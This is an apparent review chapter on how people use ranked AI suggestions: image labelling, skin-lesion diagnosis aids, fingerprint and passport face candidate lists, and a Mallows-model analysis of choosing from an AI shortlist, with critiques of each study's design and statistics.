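The gain with C is also statistically fragile because it rests on only 41 people, 20 with full shading and 21 without. The margin of error, from 2% to 28% higher odds, is about what one would expect if their nearly 8,000 answers were treated as independent, which answers from the same person are not. The analysis also did not adjust for how well each group did before seeing the AI, so a small difference in skill between the groups could produce a gap of three percentage points. The loss with A is larger and so harder to attribute to chance, though the same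 problem applies. Subramanian and colleagues' confidence bars had no detectable effect on people choosing among five suggestions, which is another reason to expect modest benefits from displays like these.

### Beyond sixteen familiar categories

Many psychologists have argued that people are averse to algorithms, especially after seeing them make mistakes. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) use the noisy-image results to challenge this as a general claim. In some well-known experiments on algorithm aversion, people watched an algorithm perform and then decided once whether to rely on it, without learning how their decision turned out. They could not choose which of its answers to accept. The people who labelled noisy photographs made that choice nearly 200 times, with feedback, and made it sensibly.

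This result counts against the claim that people always misuse AI advice. It is weaker evidence that they generally use it well, because the task was favourable in several ways that the researchers point out. Almost everyone is an expert at recognising cats and chairs, and has a good sense of when a picture is too blurred to judge reliably. Rating their confidence may have made participants think harder about each answer. They also saw the right answer immediately, so they could learn how far to trust dark and pale squares, whereas a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out.

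Results from other tasks are less encouraging. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses, colonoscopies, deepfakes and online reviews. When the AI was right and the person had first answered differently, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person had been right, people kept their own answer 80% of the time. In terms of the model above, s was 0.34 for good advice and 0.20 for bad advice, so people could tell good advice from bad, but not well.

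The AI was right in 77% of cases, so people's reluctance to change their answers did more harm than good. Per 100 cases, they rejected about 14 of the AI's correct answers and avoided about 10 of its errors, which would make them about three or four points less accurate than the AI. Berger and colleagues had a person and the AI answer separately, and asked a second person to decide when they disagreed. This was on average 4.5 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

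Confidence displays also depend on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. In Xu and colleagues' tests on questions about science, facts and deception, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so shading its answers by confidence would have given people little help in deciding which ones to reject.

The display also works poorly when there are many labels. People can take in 16 squares at a glance, but not the 1,000 labels that Zhang and colleagues' participants had to search. A designer would have to hide most of them, which would bring back the problem of missing labels.

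Even when the display suits the task, people who can use the AI's advice well may choose not to at work. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers did a similar task, with the same 16 categories and noisy pictures from the same source, and avoided the AI's advice when an evaluator could see them taking it.

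## Doctors given ranked diagnoses for skin images

Doctors who diagnose skin lesions from images have a harder task than the crowd workers who used the shaded grid, because many of the possible diagnoses look alike. Mistakes are also more serious, because some of the lesions are cancers. Most of the experiments use dermoscopic images, which are magnified views of the skin.

### Seven diagnoses, each with a probability

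For *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. Each batch contained 28 images, four from each of seven kinds of pigmented lesion. The team classed three of the kinds as malignant, among them melanoma, and four as benign, among them ordinary moles. People chose a diagnosis, saw one of four kinds of help, and chose again:

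- bars showing the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- a single number, the AI's probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the AI had picked from a database
- bars showing how often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis

The AI was a ResNet-34, a somewhat deeper version of the ResNet-18 that labelled the Samoyed. Its seven probabilities raised people's accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The bars from human raters also helped, but the malignancy score and the similar images did not. People also took 16.5 seconds per answer with the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities. The malignancy score was unlikely to help in this task, because a lesion that is "84% malignant" could still be any of three cancers.

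With all seven diagnoses weighted equally, as in the batches, the AI's first choice was right 77.7% of the time, so people with its help were about as accurate as the AI alone. Accuracy was higher than that of both the AI and physicians alone only when the researchers averaged the AI's probabilities with the votes of three to five people, though the paper's abstract credits the improvement to good AI support. On 600 images, single raters scored 64.8%, groups 73.7%, the AI's first choice 76.9%, and groups combined with the AI 81.0%. Nobody in the combined groups had to decide whether to take the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues apply the same principle by collecting the human and AI answers separately.

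People who changed their diagnosis almost always switched to the AI's first choice, and they switched more often when the AI gave it a much higher probability than their original choice. Those who kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's first choice had usually picked its second or third. This pattern isn't necessarily a bias, because the first choice was the most likely to be right.

### Experience and deliberately wrong advice

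The least experienced raters changed 26.0% of their diagnoses and the experts 14.7%. Experts gained 13.4 percentage points on cases where they were unsure, but on cases where they were confident they lost 0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The team counted an answer as confident if it was faster than that person's average. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it at all, which goes a little further than the result supports. An average gain of zero can include some useful corrections, and confident experts who disagreed with the AI switched to its choice 30% of the time.

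In a second experiment with 155 raters, the team altered the AI's output so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. The median rater gained 9.5 points with normal predictions and lost 6.3 points with the altered ones. Raters at every level of experience were vulnerable, including those with more than ten years' practice.

It is unclear whether real AI errors would do more or less damage than these invented ones. A real error often comes with a lower probability, which gives the doctor a reason to doubt it, whereas the altered bars could show a high probability for a wrong diagnosis. But real errors also tend to occur on difficult images. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that dermatologists make more mistakes on the images that neural networks misclassify, some of which are too blurred to read. Doctors may therefore be less able to correct the AI's own errors than errors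 that researchers introduced on easier images.

### Longer lists and less specialised readers

Jain, Way and colleagues (2021) had 20 primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners review 1,048 past cases from a remote dermatology service, with and without a tool that lists likely skin conditions. With the tool, the physicians' agreement with a panel of dermatologists rose from 48% to 58% of cases, and the nurse practitioners' from 46% to 58%. An earlier version of the system had ranked the panel's diagnosis first in 66% of a different set of cases. The assisted clinicians were therefore probably less accurate than the AI's first choice, but we can't be sure because the cases were different.

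Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on the same cases in two newer experiments, reported in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*. They used PanDerm, a model trained on over two million skin images. The first experiment used the same website and collection of test images as Tschandl and colleagues, and again showed bars for seven diagnoses, this time with the numbers beside them. With PanDerm's help, the accuracy of 41 clinicians rose from 69% to 80%, while PanDerm alone scored 81%. Clinicians with low scores on an introductory test gained 17 points, those in the middle 12, and the best 6.

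In the second experiment, 37 readers diagnosed ordinary clinical photographs covering 128 conditions. Twenty were dermatologists or dermatology trainees, and the other 17 were mostly general practitioners and junior doctors. Readers typed a diagnosis and up to two alternatives, saw PanDerm's three most probable diagnoses, and could then revise their answers. Three dermatologists scored each answer from 1 (a potentially dangerous mistake) to 4 (an exact match).

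The average score of the readers' first diagnoses rose from 2.83 to 3.08, only about a third of the way to the 3.6 that PanDerm scored alone. The share of cases in which their three diagnoses included the right one rose from 54% to 63%. Generalists changed 28.6% of their diagnoses, compared with 12.9% for the dermatology group, and improved more.

Yan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to clinicians following the AI's advice selectively, which they describe as balanced use that preserves the clinicians' autonomy. But selective use helps only if people select well, and these readers would have scored half a point higher by copying the first suggestion. Part of PanDerm's lead may come from the task's design, since readers had to think of a diagnosis and type it, while the AI's answers came from a known set of conditions. That difference can't explain why readers kept their own answers after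 seeing PanDerm's list.

### When dermatologists rely on the AI

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports how often help turned a right answer into a wrong one, which the averages above do not show. Its 223 dermatologists, who averaged 15 years' experience, each rated 24 lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw an AI score on the same scale and could move the slider again. With only two possible answers, such a score contains the same information as a ranked list of both.

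The researchers told the dermatologists that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |

Dermatologists changed 88 of their 3,422 right answers (2.6%) to wrong ones, and nearly all of these changes followed wrong advice. They also changed 142 wrong answers to right ones. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, while the AI's was 79%.

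The departure rate d was 29.5% and the recovery rate r was 43.9%. The dermatologists gave a wrong final answer in 1,251 cases where the AI was right. The AI was wrong in only 1,115 cases, so the dermatologists would have been less accurate than the AI even if they had corrected all of its errors.

When the AI was right and the dermatologist had been wrong, the dermatologist ended up right only 10% of the time, compared with 34% across the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues. Wrong advice turned 14% of the right first answers it contradicted into wrong ones. The scoring partly explains why dermatologists seemed to prefer wrong advice to right advice. Any slider position from 41 to 60 counted as wrong, so on a melanoma, someone who moved from 62 to 58 went from right to wrong, while someone who started at 20 had to move past 60 to be right. Measured by how far they moved the slider, dermatologists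 gave slightly more weight to right advice than to wrong advice.

The AI's scores also gave the dermatologists little help in telling right advice from wrong. Küper and colleagues placed every score at random between 15 and 25 points from one end of the scale, so wrong scores looked as confident as right ones. Dermatologists who trusted the system more accepted more of its right advice but also gave up more of their own right answers. More experienced dermatologists relied on it less. Improvement did not differ significantly between those with up to five years' experience and those with more.

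Tschandl and colleagues had argued that a malignancy score fails when the task calls for a specific diagnosis. In this experiment the score suited the task but still barely helped, so a mismatch between display and task cannot be the only reason such scores help so little. Wrong advice did similar damage in the two studies, at six or seven points, but the benefit from ordinary or correct advice differed.

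Doctors in another study accepted far more advice. In *DermINO* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), 23 dermatology image specialists had 20 seconds for each of 119 dermoscopic images. Two weeks later, they saw the images again with predictions from DermINO, the team's own AI. Their accuracy rose from 73.7% to 90.9%, but DermINO alone scored 95.8%. These totals imply that the specialists got between 5% and 10% of the images DermINO got right wrong. They were also more likely to be wrong where DermINO was wrong, which the team attributes to them following its suggestions.

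| Experiment | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues, seven diagnoses | 63.6% | 77.0% | 77.7% |
| Yan and colleagues, seven diagnoses | 69% | 80% | 81% |
| Yan and colleagues, 128 conditions (score from 1 to 4) | 2.83 | 3.08 | 3.6 |
| Küper and colleagues, benign or malignant | 64% | 65% | 79% |
| Xu, Cheng and colleagues, two sets of diagnoses | 73.7% | 90.9% | 95.8% |

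### What the second diagnosis is worth

All but one of these scores count every wrong answer as equally bad, but doctors consider some mistakes worse than others. Suppose the AI gives a lesion a 70% probability of being an ordinary mole, 20% of being a melanoma and 10% of being a harmless keratosis. "Mole" is the answer most likely to be correct, but a doctor deciding what to do about the lesion may well order a biopsy because of the 20% chance of melanoma.

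Let p be the probability of cancer, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm, such as an unnecessary biopsy. Leaving the lesion alone has an expected cost of pM, and a biopsy has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The biopsy is the better choice whenever

p > F/(M + F)

The threshold is 20% if a missed cancer is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 5% if it is nineteen times as bad. A doctor who answered "melanoma" at such low probabilities would be wrong most of the time and have a high departure rate, but might serve patients better than one who always took the first suggestion.

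The raters in the 2020 experiment seem to have reasoned somewhat like this without being told to. They switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis at an AI malignancy probability that averaged below 25%. For a later test of the AI as a filter, Tschandl and colleagues used the raters' cut-off of 17%, which would be the right threshold if a missed cancer were about five times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is only a rough guide to how the raters weighed the two errors, because it assumes they took the AI's probabilities at face value.

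A trial at two South Korean hospitals shows the drawback of using a list this way. Kim, Na and colleagues (2022) enrolled 285 patients with suspicious growths in the trial, reported in *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions*. Of these patients, 144 were in a group whose doctors had an algorithm's help. According to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, the algorithm's first diagnosis caught 52.2% of the cancers and correctly cleared 93.4% of the benign lesions. Counting its top three diagnoses raised the share of cancers caught to 78.3% but lowered the share of benign lesions correctly cleared to 66.1%.

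These percentages fit a group of 23 cancers and 121 benign lesions. If those were the counts, the longer list caught six more cancers (18 instead of 12) and raised 33 more false alarms (41 instead of 8). Acting on any cancer in the top three would then be worthwhile if missing a cancer were more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. With only 23 cancers, though, the true ratio could be quite different.

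Doctors don't have to act on every diagnosis the AI lists. Tschandl and colleagues also asked 11 physicians to reconsider lesions from their own clinics, without telling them that they had treated these patients before. With the AI's seven probabilities, the physicians switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, and the number of cancers they switched to monitoring did not increase. This reduction in false alarms is a small result, but it concerns what doctors would do, which a diagnostic score does not measure.

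A list can also be useful when the doctor cannot tell which of its diagnoses is correct. *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer*, a 2024 review, points out that if the top three diagnoses are managed the same way, a patient can start treatment while waiting for further tests. An exact-match score would count it as an error if the doctor named the wrong one of the three.

A ranked list doesn't help if it leaves out the cancer. An average over many conditions can hide that failure, as it did when the consumer app Aysa was tested in India. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* gives the app's top-three sensitivity as 86.1% across 12 groups of skin disease, but reports a "top sensitivity" of only 10% for malignant tumours. The four-point scale that Yan and colleagues used partly separates dangerous mistakes from harmless ones, but its average still rises by the same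 amount when a harmless mistake replaces a dangerous one as when an exact match replaces a near match.

### Lists from general-purpose models

Doctors can now get a ranked list of diagnoses by showing a chatbot a photograph. Several studies from 2026 measured how good these lists are before any doctor uses them, and the results depend heavily on the task.

In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, four chatbots diagnosed nail disorders much less accurately than dermatologists did. The 17 dermatologists gave the right diagnosis first in 70.6% of cases and included it somewhere among their suggestions in 80.3%. For ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude together, the figures were 25% and 35%. A dermatologist given one of these lists would find the right answer below the first item in only one case in ten, and would do much better to trust their own judgement. Judging by the intervals around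 the scores, each model was probably tested on about 20 cases, which is too few to rank the four. Newer versions may do better.

*Accuracy of AI Tools in the Diagnosis* found that, for lesions of the mouth, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot often listed the right diagnosis but failed to put it first. Such a list can help a doctor who recognises the right item, even when the first one is wrong. But Copilot also failed to process many of the images and was worse at flagging suspicious lesions, so its lists may have often included the right diagnosis only because they were broad.

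The user's ability to recognise the right item matters a great deal. In a trial with members of the public, participants identified 7.9% of skin conditions from photographs using web searches and 22.8% using an AI tool (Lutton, 2026). When panels of dermatologists secretly supplied the tool's predictions, participants still identified only 36.2%.

In *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, Italian physicians rated their agreement with three diagnoses that ChatGPT had proposed for a written case. Their average rating was 4.07 for the first diagnosis, which was correct, 1.82 for the second and 2.57 for the third. They rated the third above the second, so the list's order alone does not explain their ratings.

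In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for three diagnoses for each of 656 photographs of biopsied lesions. Gemini had better general accuracy. Because some errors do more harm than others, they also counted "lethal misses", cases where a confirmed cancer was missing from all three diagnoses. For a doctor using the list to decide on a biopsy, the rate of lethal misses is more informative than the accuracy of the first diagnosis.

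## Fingerprint and face examiners given candidate lists

Police laboratories and passport offices also give their staff ranked lists, but the items are records of individual people instead of diagnoses or kinds of object. Software searches a database for the records most like a fingerprint from a crime scene or a photograph from a passport application. An examiner then compares the candidates with the original and decides whether any comes from the same person.

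### How a search produces candidates

Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, describe the usual steps in a fingerprint search. An examiner uploads the mark from the crime scene to an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS). The software, sometimes with the examiner's help, maps features such as the points where ridges end or split. It compares this map with those of the prints in the database and returns the prints with the highest similarity scores. Examiners typically compare the top 10 to 20 with the mark.

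Face searches also return the most similar records. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) reports that these searches generally have two settings, the number of faces to return and the minimum similarity a face needs to be listed. If the minimum is high enough, a search can return no faces.

A classifier with a fixed set of labels divides a total probability of 1 among them, which assumes that one of them is right. A fingerprint or face search ranks candidates by similarity, without assuming that the right person is among them. Without a minimum score, the search always returns a first candidate, even if the person who left the mark has never had their fingerprints taken. "None of these" can therefore be the correct answer, and in criminal casework it is the most common one. In those cases the first candidate is always wrong, and the examiner can be right only by rejecting the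 whole list.

The right person can also be in the database but missing from the list. This can happen when the mark is smudged or the stored print does not include the part of the finger that touched the surface. CSAFE (2025), a forensic science centre at Iowa State University, summarises a test in which examiners found no match for 41% of the prints even though the source was in the database. Examiners overlooked a correct candidate returned by the software in only two cases, so nearly all the failures came from the search, mostly on poor-quality prints. The examiners made no false identifications.

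### Moving the true match up and down the list

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether a candidate's rank affects how examiners judge it. Twenty-three working examiners each received a candidate list for each of 160 fingerprint marks of medium or low quality. Half the lists had 10 candidates and half had 20, for 55,200 comparisons in all. The examiners believed this was normal casework. They had to judge every candidate a match, a non-match or inconclusive, even after finding a match. Dror and Wertheim published the work with two colleagues in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* in 2012.

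About half the lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom. They varied its position between examiners, so one examiner might see a mark's true match in first place while another saw the same print in twentieth.

This design isolates the effect of rank because the two images stay the same when the candidate's position in the list changes. If examiners miss a print more often in twentieth place than in first, the print itself cannot be the reason. Most of the labelling experiments could not separate the effect of rank from the effect of the suggestion itself, because the first suggestion was also the label to which the AI gave the highest probability.

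The examiners missed 502 of the 1,832 true matches (27%) by calling them non-matches or inconclusive. The number of matches at each position can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Position of the true match | Matches shown | Missed, lists of 10 | Missed, lists of 20 | Missed, all lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 920 | 26% | 27% | 26% |
| Second or third | 304 | 31% | 26% | 28% |
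| Eighth or fifteenth | 304 | 30% | 32% | 31% |
| Bottom | 304 | 24% | 29% | 26% |

A match's position in the candidate list had no significant effect on how often examiners missed it. They missed 26.2% of matches at the top and 28.6% of those lower down. The margin of error on that difference is about four percentage points either way, so a moderate effect is possible. But the miss rate in the table does not rise steadily down the list, and examiners missed matches at the very bottom about as often as those at the top.

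Examiners did spend significantly longer on the true match when it came first than when it appeared in any of the other three positions. The average times appear only in a graph. The time recorded for the bottom position included the seconds examiners needed to submit the finished list, so the real difference between the first and bottom positions was larger than the measured one.

Dror and Wertheim connect the two results by arguing that examiners look at lower candidates more briefly and so miss more of them. Their statistical model does show a larger effect of position when comparisons were quick. If its times are in seconds, which fits the overall miss rate, the model gives these chances of missing a match:

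| Time on the comparison | Match at the top | Match lower down |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 42% | 55% |
| 1 minute | 34% | 39% |
| 5 minutes | 24% | 20% |

The lines cross at a little over two minutes, which helps explain why the average effect is so small. But the researchers did not control how long examiners looked. An examiner who wrongly thinks two prints obviously differ will move on quickly, so the mistake may cause the short time rather than result from it. Position also affects time, so the quick comparisons at the top of the list may involve different prints and examiners from the quick ones lower down. The experiment is good evidence that rank changes how long experts look, but weak evidence that it makes them miss matches.

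False identifications were rare (49 in 55,200 comparisons) and clustered in the first two positions. The report graphs their positions, and its fitted model implies that about three fifths were in first or second place. If position had made no difference, those two places would have held 20% of them in lists of 10 and 10% in lists of 20.

However, the design does not separate the effects of rank and resemblance on these errors. The researchers moved the true match but left the other prints in the software's order, so a wrong print near the top was also among the most similar. Dror and Wertheim reply that some of the errors occurred when the true match was further down the same list, and that resemblance would have led examiners to it. But examiners failed to recognise the true match more than a quarter of the time, and when they did, they could still pick the most similar wrong print.

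Many of the false identifications may also have been slips. In 37 of the 49 cases, the examiner marked more than one candidate on the list as a match, perhaps by clicking twice. These 37 include all four errors on lists of 20 that contained the true match, so in those four cases the examiner may have identified the right print as well. In the other 12 cases, the wrongly identified candidates were still mostly near the top of the list.

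The miss rate of 27% looks high compared with the two misses in the test that CSAFE describes. The tests used different marks, but the way the lists were built probably matters too. Software usually returns the matching print when the mark is clear enough, and people probably find such pairs easier as well. But Dror and Wertheim inserted the matching print whether or not the software would have found it.

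### Why every wrong face looks like the right one

Few of the wrong faces in a candidate list are as easy to reject as a wrong label like "Arctic fox" for the pet Samoyed, because the software chose every face for its resemblance to the person in the photograph.

A larger database is likely to contain closer lookalikes. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like a passport applicant to fool a reviewer. A database of 1,000 people will probably contain no such person, but a database of a million will contain about ten. If the software ranks them well, they can fill an eight-face candidate list. Fingerprint examiners face the same problem, and call very similar prints from different people close non-matches.

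White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people use these lists. They used real Australian passport photographs and the commercial program Cognitec DBScan, which searched more than a million images and returned the eight most similar faces. On half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants could choose one of the eight faces or say that the applicant was not on the list.

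In the first experiment, 36 students were right on 45% of lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The older photographs were on average about six years old for children and nearly ten for adults, but children's faces change faster. The second experiment compared three groups, with a limit of 18 seconds per list:

| Group | People | Correct on all lists |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
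| Passport staff who review such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

White and colleagues describe the error rates as equivalent whether or not the applicant was on the list, so untrained people were wrong on roughly half of each type of list. (The separate rates appear only in graphs.) Every error was a false match when the applicant was absent, but when the applicant was present, people could also err by saying that nobody matched. One of the researchers wrote in Route Fifty that the average person chose the wrong face 40% of the time (*Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers*, 2018).

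Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the review staff. That strategy would never catch a fraudulent application, but the comparison shows how many false matches the staff made. The staff check about 60 lists a day at work, yet they were no more accurate than untrained people, and their accuracy was unrelated to length of employment.

The specialists were about 18 percentage points more accurate than the untrained group when the applicant was in the candidate list, and 25 points more accurate when the applicant was not. They missed the applicant about as often as the others but chose the wrong face less often, so their advantage was in noticing that two similar faces belonged to different people. With only seven specialists, the size of the advantage is uncertain. They may also have been good at the task before any training.

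Participants in the same study were right on 52% of lists for non-white applicants and 48% for white ones, although people usually find faces of other ethnic groups harder to match. Database size may explain the difference. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to search and may have found closer lookalikes. The researchers had not planned this comparison and offer the explanation only as a possibility.

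These results show little about the effect of rank, because White and colleagues put the eight faces in random order. They also do not show whether people were more accurate than the software, because the researchers inserted the applicant's photograph themselves and did not measure how often the software would have ranked it first. In a separate benchmark on police photographs, the program included the right person among its first eight candidates about 90% of the time. White and colleagues suggest halving such figures to estimate the accuracy of the whole system.

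Half the lists in the experiment contained the applicant, far more than in real passport work. By one estimate cited in the paper, about one application in 400 is fraudulent. If reviewers wrongly chose somebody on half of the other 399 lists, they would raise about 200 false alarms for every fraud. Real reviewers would presumably become more cautious, but they would then probably miss more of the rare true matches.

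### One verdict on one pair of faces

Experiments that show a single pair of faces make it easier to compare people with the AI. The AI classifies the two photographs as the same person or different people, and the participant makes the final decision. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used Facenet, a 2015 model that was right on about 93% of the pairs. These experiments show how people treat a single verdict, not a ranked list.

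The 94 participants in the first experiment judged some pairs of faces unaided and others with the AI's verdict. The researchers described the same AI as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Participants were least accurate without the AI. But only 30 of them scored higher than the AI when they believed it was 95% accurate, the same number as without its advice. 31 did so when it was described as 70% accurate, and 40 when no accuracy was stated. Each of these numbers is less than half of the participants. Kokje and colleagues report that aided people had not surpassed the AI in any of the earlier face-matching experiments they reviewed.

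Describing the verdicts as 70% accurate instead of 95% made people more likely to reject them, whether they were right or wrong. People's odds of answering correctly were 17% lower when the verdict was right and about 44% higher when it was wrong. The drop applied to far more cases, because right verdicts were about thirteen times as common as wrong ones.

A second paper by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), varied when people saw the AI's advice. Participants could request a verdict, request a similarity rating, or see the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their first answer. None of these methods significantly changed overall accuracy compared with showing the advice immediately. People followed verdicts more when they had asked for them. Like the veterinary radiologists who answered first, they were less likely to follow the AI once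 they had committed to a different answer, whether the AI was right or wrong.

Combining the examiner's and the algorithm's judgments by a fixed rule, as Tschandl and colleagues did with skin diagnoses, may work better. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which combining one facial examiner's similarity ratings with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy on the test.

### Shuffling lists, hiding scores and showing fewer candidates

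If rank biases examiners, laboratories could put the candidates in random order. Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch national police are considering this, along with removing the scores, but say it needs more research. Existing evidence gives little reason to expect that random ordering would reduce errors. In a second experiment, Dror and Wertheim found that examiners' odds of missing a true match were 47% higher with reordered lists than with lists in the software's order. A third experiment, with 1,832 true matches, found no significant difference.

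Neither experiment compared the remedy, as a laboratory would use it, with a normal list. A laboratory that shuffled its lists would tell examiners that the order meant nothing and would presumably hide the scores too. In the experiments, the researchers paired images with scores at random, so a high score could appear beside a poor candidate and mislead examiners who trusted it.

Shuffling also takes more time when examiners may stop once they find a match. If the right print is usually first, they usually find it after one comparison. In a shuffled list of 20, they would need 10.5 comparisons on average. Laboratories that require examiners to check every candidate would lose much less time, and could at least expect examiners to spread their attention more evenly.

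Hiding the scores while keeping the order would remove less information. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 members of the public a suspect's photograph and three candidates with randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, people rated the face with the top score as more similar to the suspect (4.2) than those with the middle (3.6) and bottom (3.2) scores. But the scores did not detectably change whom people picked. Of the 110 who chose a candidate, 35% picked the face with the top score, 32% the middle and 34% the bottom.

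The first candidate always had the highest score, so this result is also no evidence that rank affected the choice. However, the experiment was small and could have missed a difference of several points. None of the candidates was the suspect, so it did not test whether accurate scores would have helped people find the right person. Information about criminal records had a clearer effect in a second task, where people chose the candidate with a record of similar crimes 51% of the time, about twice as often as either of the others. There is therefore better evidence for hiding irrelevant personal details than for hiding scores.

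Scores can also be very informative. Tom, Knorr and Davis (2022), in *Next Generation Identification system*, found that the gap between the first and second scores in the FBI's fingerprint search was the best sign that the first candidate was right. When the gap was at least 1,200 points, the first candidate was the true match in 99.3% of trials. Hiding the scores from examiners would remove this warning against rejecting a correct match. Stewart and Kukucka suggest a compromise: examiners record a decision before seeing the scores, then document any change. This would show when the scores had influenced an examiner, though examiners might then ignore scores that were right.

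The evidence for shorter lists is stronger, at least for faces. In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) found that lists of 100 faces led to more false matches, fewer correct identifications and slower answers than shorter lists did, among both novices and experienced reviewers. But in all three of Dror and Wertheim's experiments, examiners missed about as many fingerprints with 10 candidates as with 20. Shortening a list therefore seems useful when it is very long, but may achieve little when it is already short.

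More accurate software puts more true matches near the top, so a shorter list is less likely to leave one out. Tom and colleagues report that improvements to the FBI's algorithm reduced the number of candidates examiners compared per search.

Another proposal is to add candidates who are known to be innocent, so that choosing one exposes an error. In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, adding them reduced the share of trials in which mock fingerprint examiners declared the suspect a match from 48% to 27%. The examiners became more cautious about both true and false matches, but no better at telling them apart.

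Choosing better reviewers might help more than any of these layouts. The passport staff and specialists in White and colleagues' study ranged from 20% to 85% correct on the same kind of list. David Dobolyi led a 2026 study comparing nearly 4,000 people with six face recognition systems. He says in CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) that the systems perform about as well as higher-scoring people. An average reviewer may therefore add little, and Dobolyi recommends measuring how good reviewers are, as organisations do with the software.

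## A mathematical model of choosing from the AI's shortlist

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found in experiments that people did best with strict lists that had more than one label but not all of them. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) derived conditions under which such a gain is certain and conditions under which a loss occurs instead.

### Two noisy rankings

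Suppose a photograph has n possible labels, one of which is correct. The AI ranks all n and shows the person its top k. The person has their own ranking of the labels and must pick whichever of those k they rank highest. If k = 1, the result is the AI's first choice. If k = n, the person picks the label they would have picked alone.

Both rankings contain mistakes. Donahue and colleagues describe these mainly with the Mallows model, which dates from 1957. It starts from a true order of the labels, with the right one first, and counts how many pairs a given ranking puts the wrong way round. Each reversed pair multiplies the ranking's probability by the same factor q, between 0 and 1:

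probability of a ranking = q^(number of reversed pairs) / Z

Z is the total over all rankings, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ranking is almost always correct when q is near 0, and every order is equally likely when q is 1. The paper writes q as e^−φ, so a higher φ means a more accurate ranking, and q = 0.5 corresponds to φ = 0.693.

Only one label is right in image labelling, so a "true order" is better understood as an order of plausibility. For a photograph of a leopard, "leopard" comes first, "jaguar" second because it is the easiest mistake to make, and "cheetah" third.

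### Three labels, two of them shown

This example uses those three labels, a list of two, and q = 0.5 for both the person and the algorithm. The three labels can be ranked in six ways. The correct ranking has a weight of 1, two rankings have one reversed pair and a weight of 1/2, two have two reversed pairs and a weight of 1/4, and the completely reversed ranking has a weight of 1/8. The total is 2.625. "Leopard" comes first in two rankings, with weights of 1 and 1/2, so each party alone is right 1.5/2.625 = 57.1% of the time.

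If the person's ranking is independent of the algorithm's, the person ranks "leopard" above "jaguar" 66.7% of the time and above "cheetah" 76.2% of the time.

| Algorithm's order | Probability | Chance that the person picks "leopard" from the top two |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard, jaguar, cheetah | 38.1% | 66.7% |
| Leopard, cheetah, jaguar | 19.0% | 76.2% |
| Jaguar, leopard, cheetah | 19.0% | 66.7% |
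| Cheetah, leopard, jaguar | 9.5% | 76.2% |
| Jaguar, cheetah, leopard | 9.5% | 0% |
| Cheetah, jaguar, leopard | 4.8% | 0% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives a joint accuracy of 59.9%, 2.7 percentage points better than either party alone. The departure rate d is 30.2% and the recovery rate r is 46.6%.

When the list holds "leopard" and "jaguar", the person's choices leave accuracy unchanged, because they replace a correct first suggestion with a wrong one on 12.7% of photographs and correct a wrong one on another 12.7%. The whole gain comes from lists of "leopard" and "cheetah", where they introduce an error on 4.5% and correct one on 7.3%. So the person helps only when they can easily spot the algorithm's mistake.

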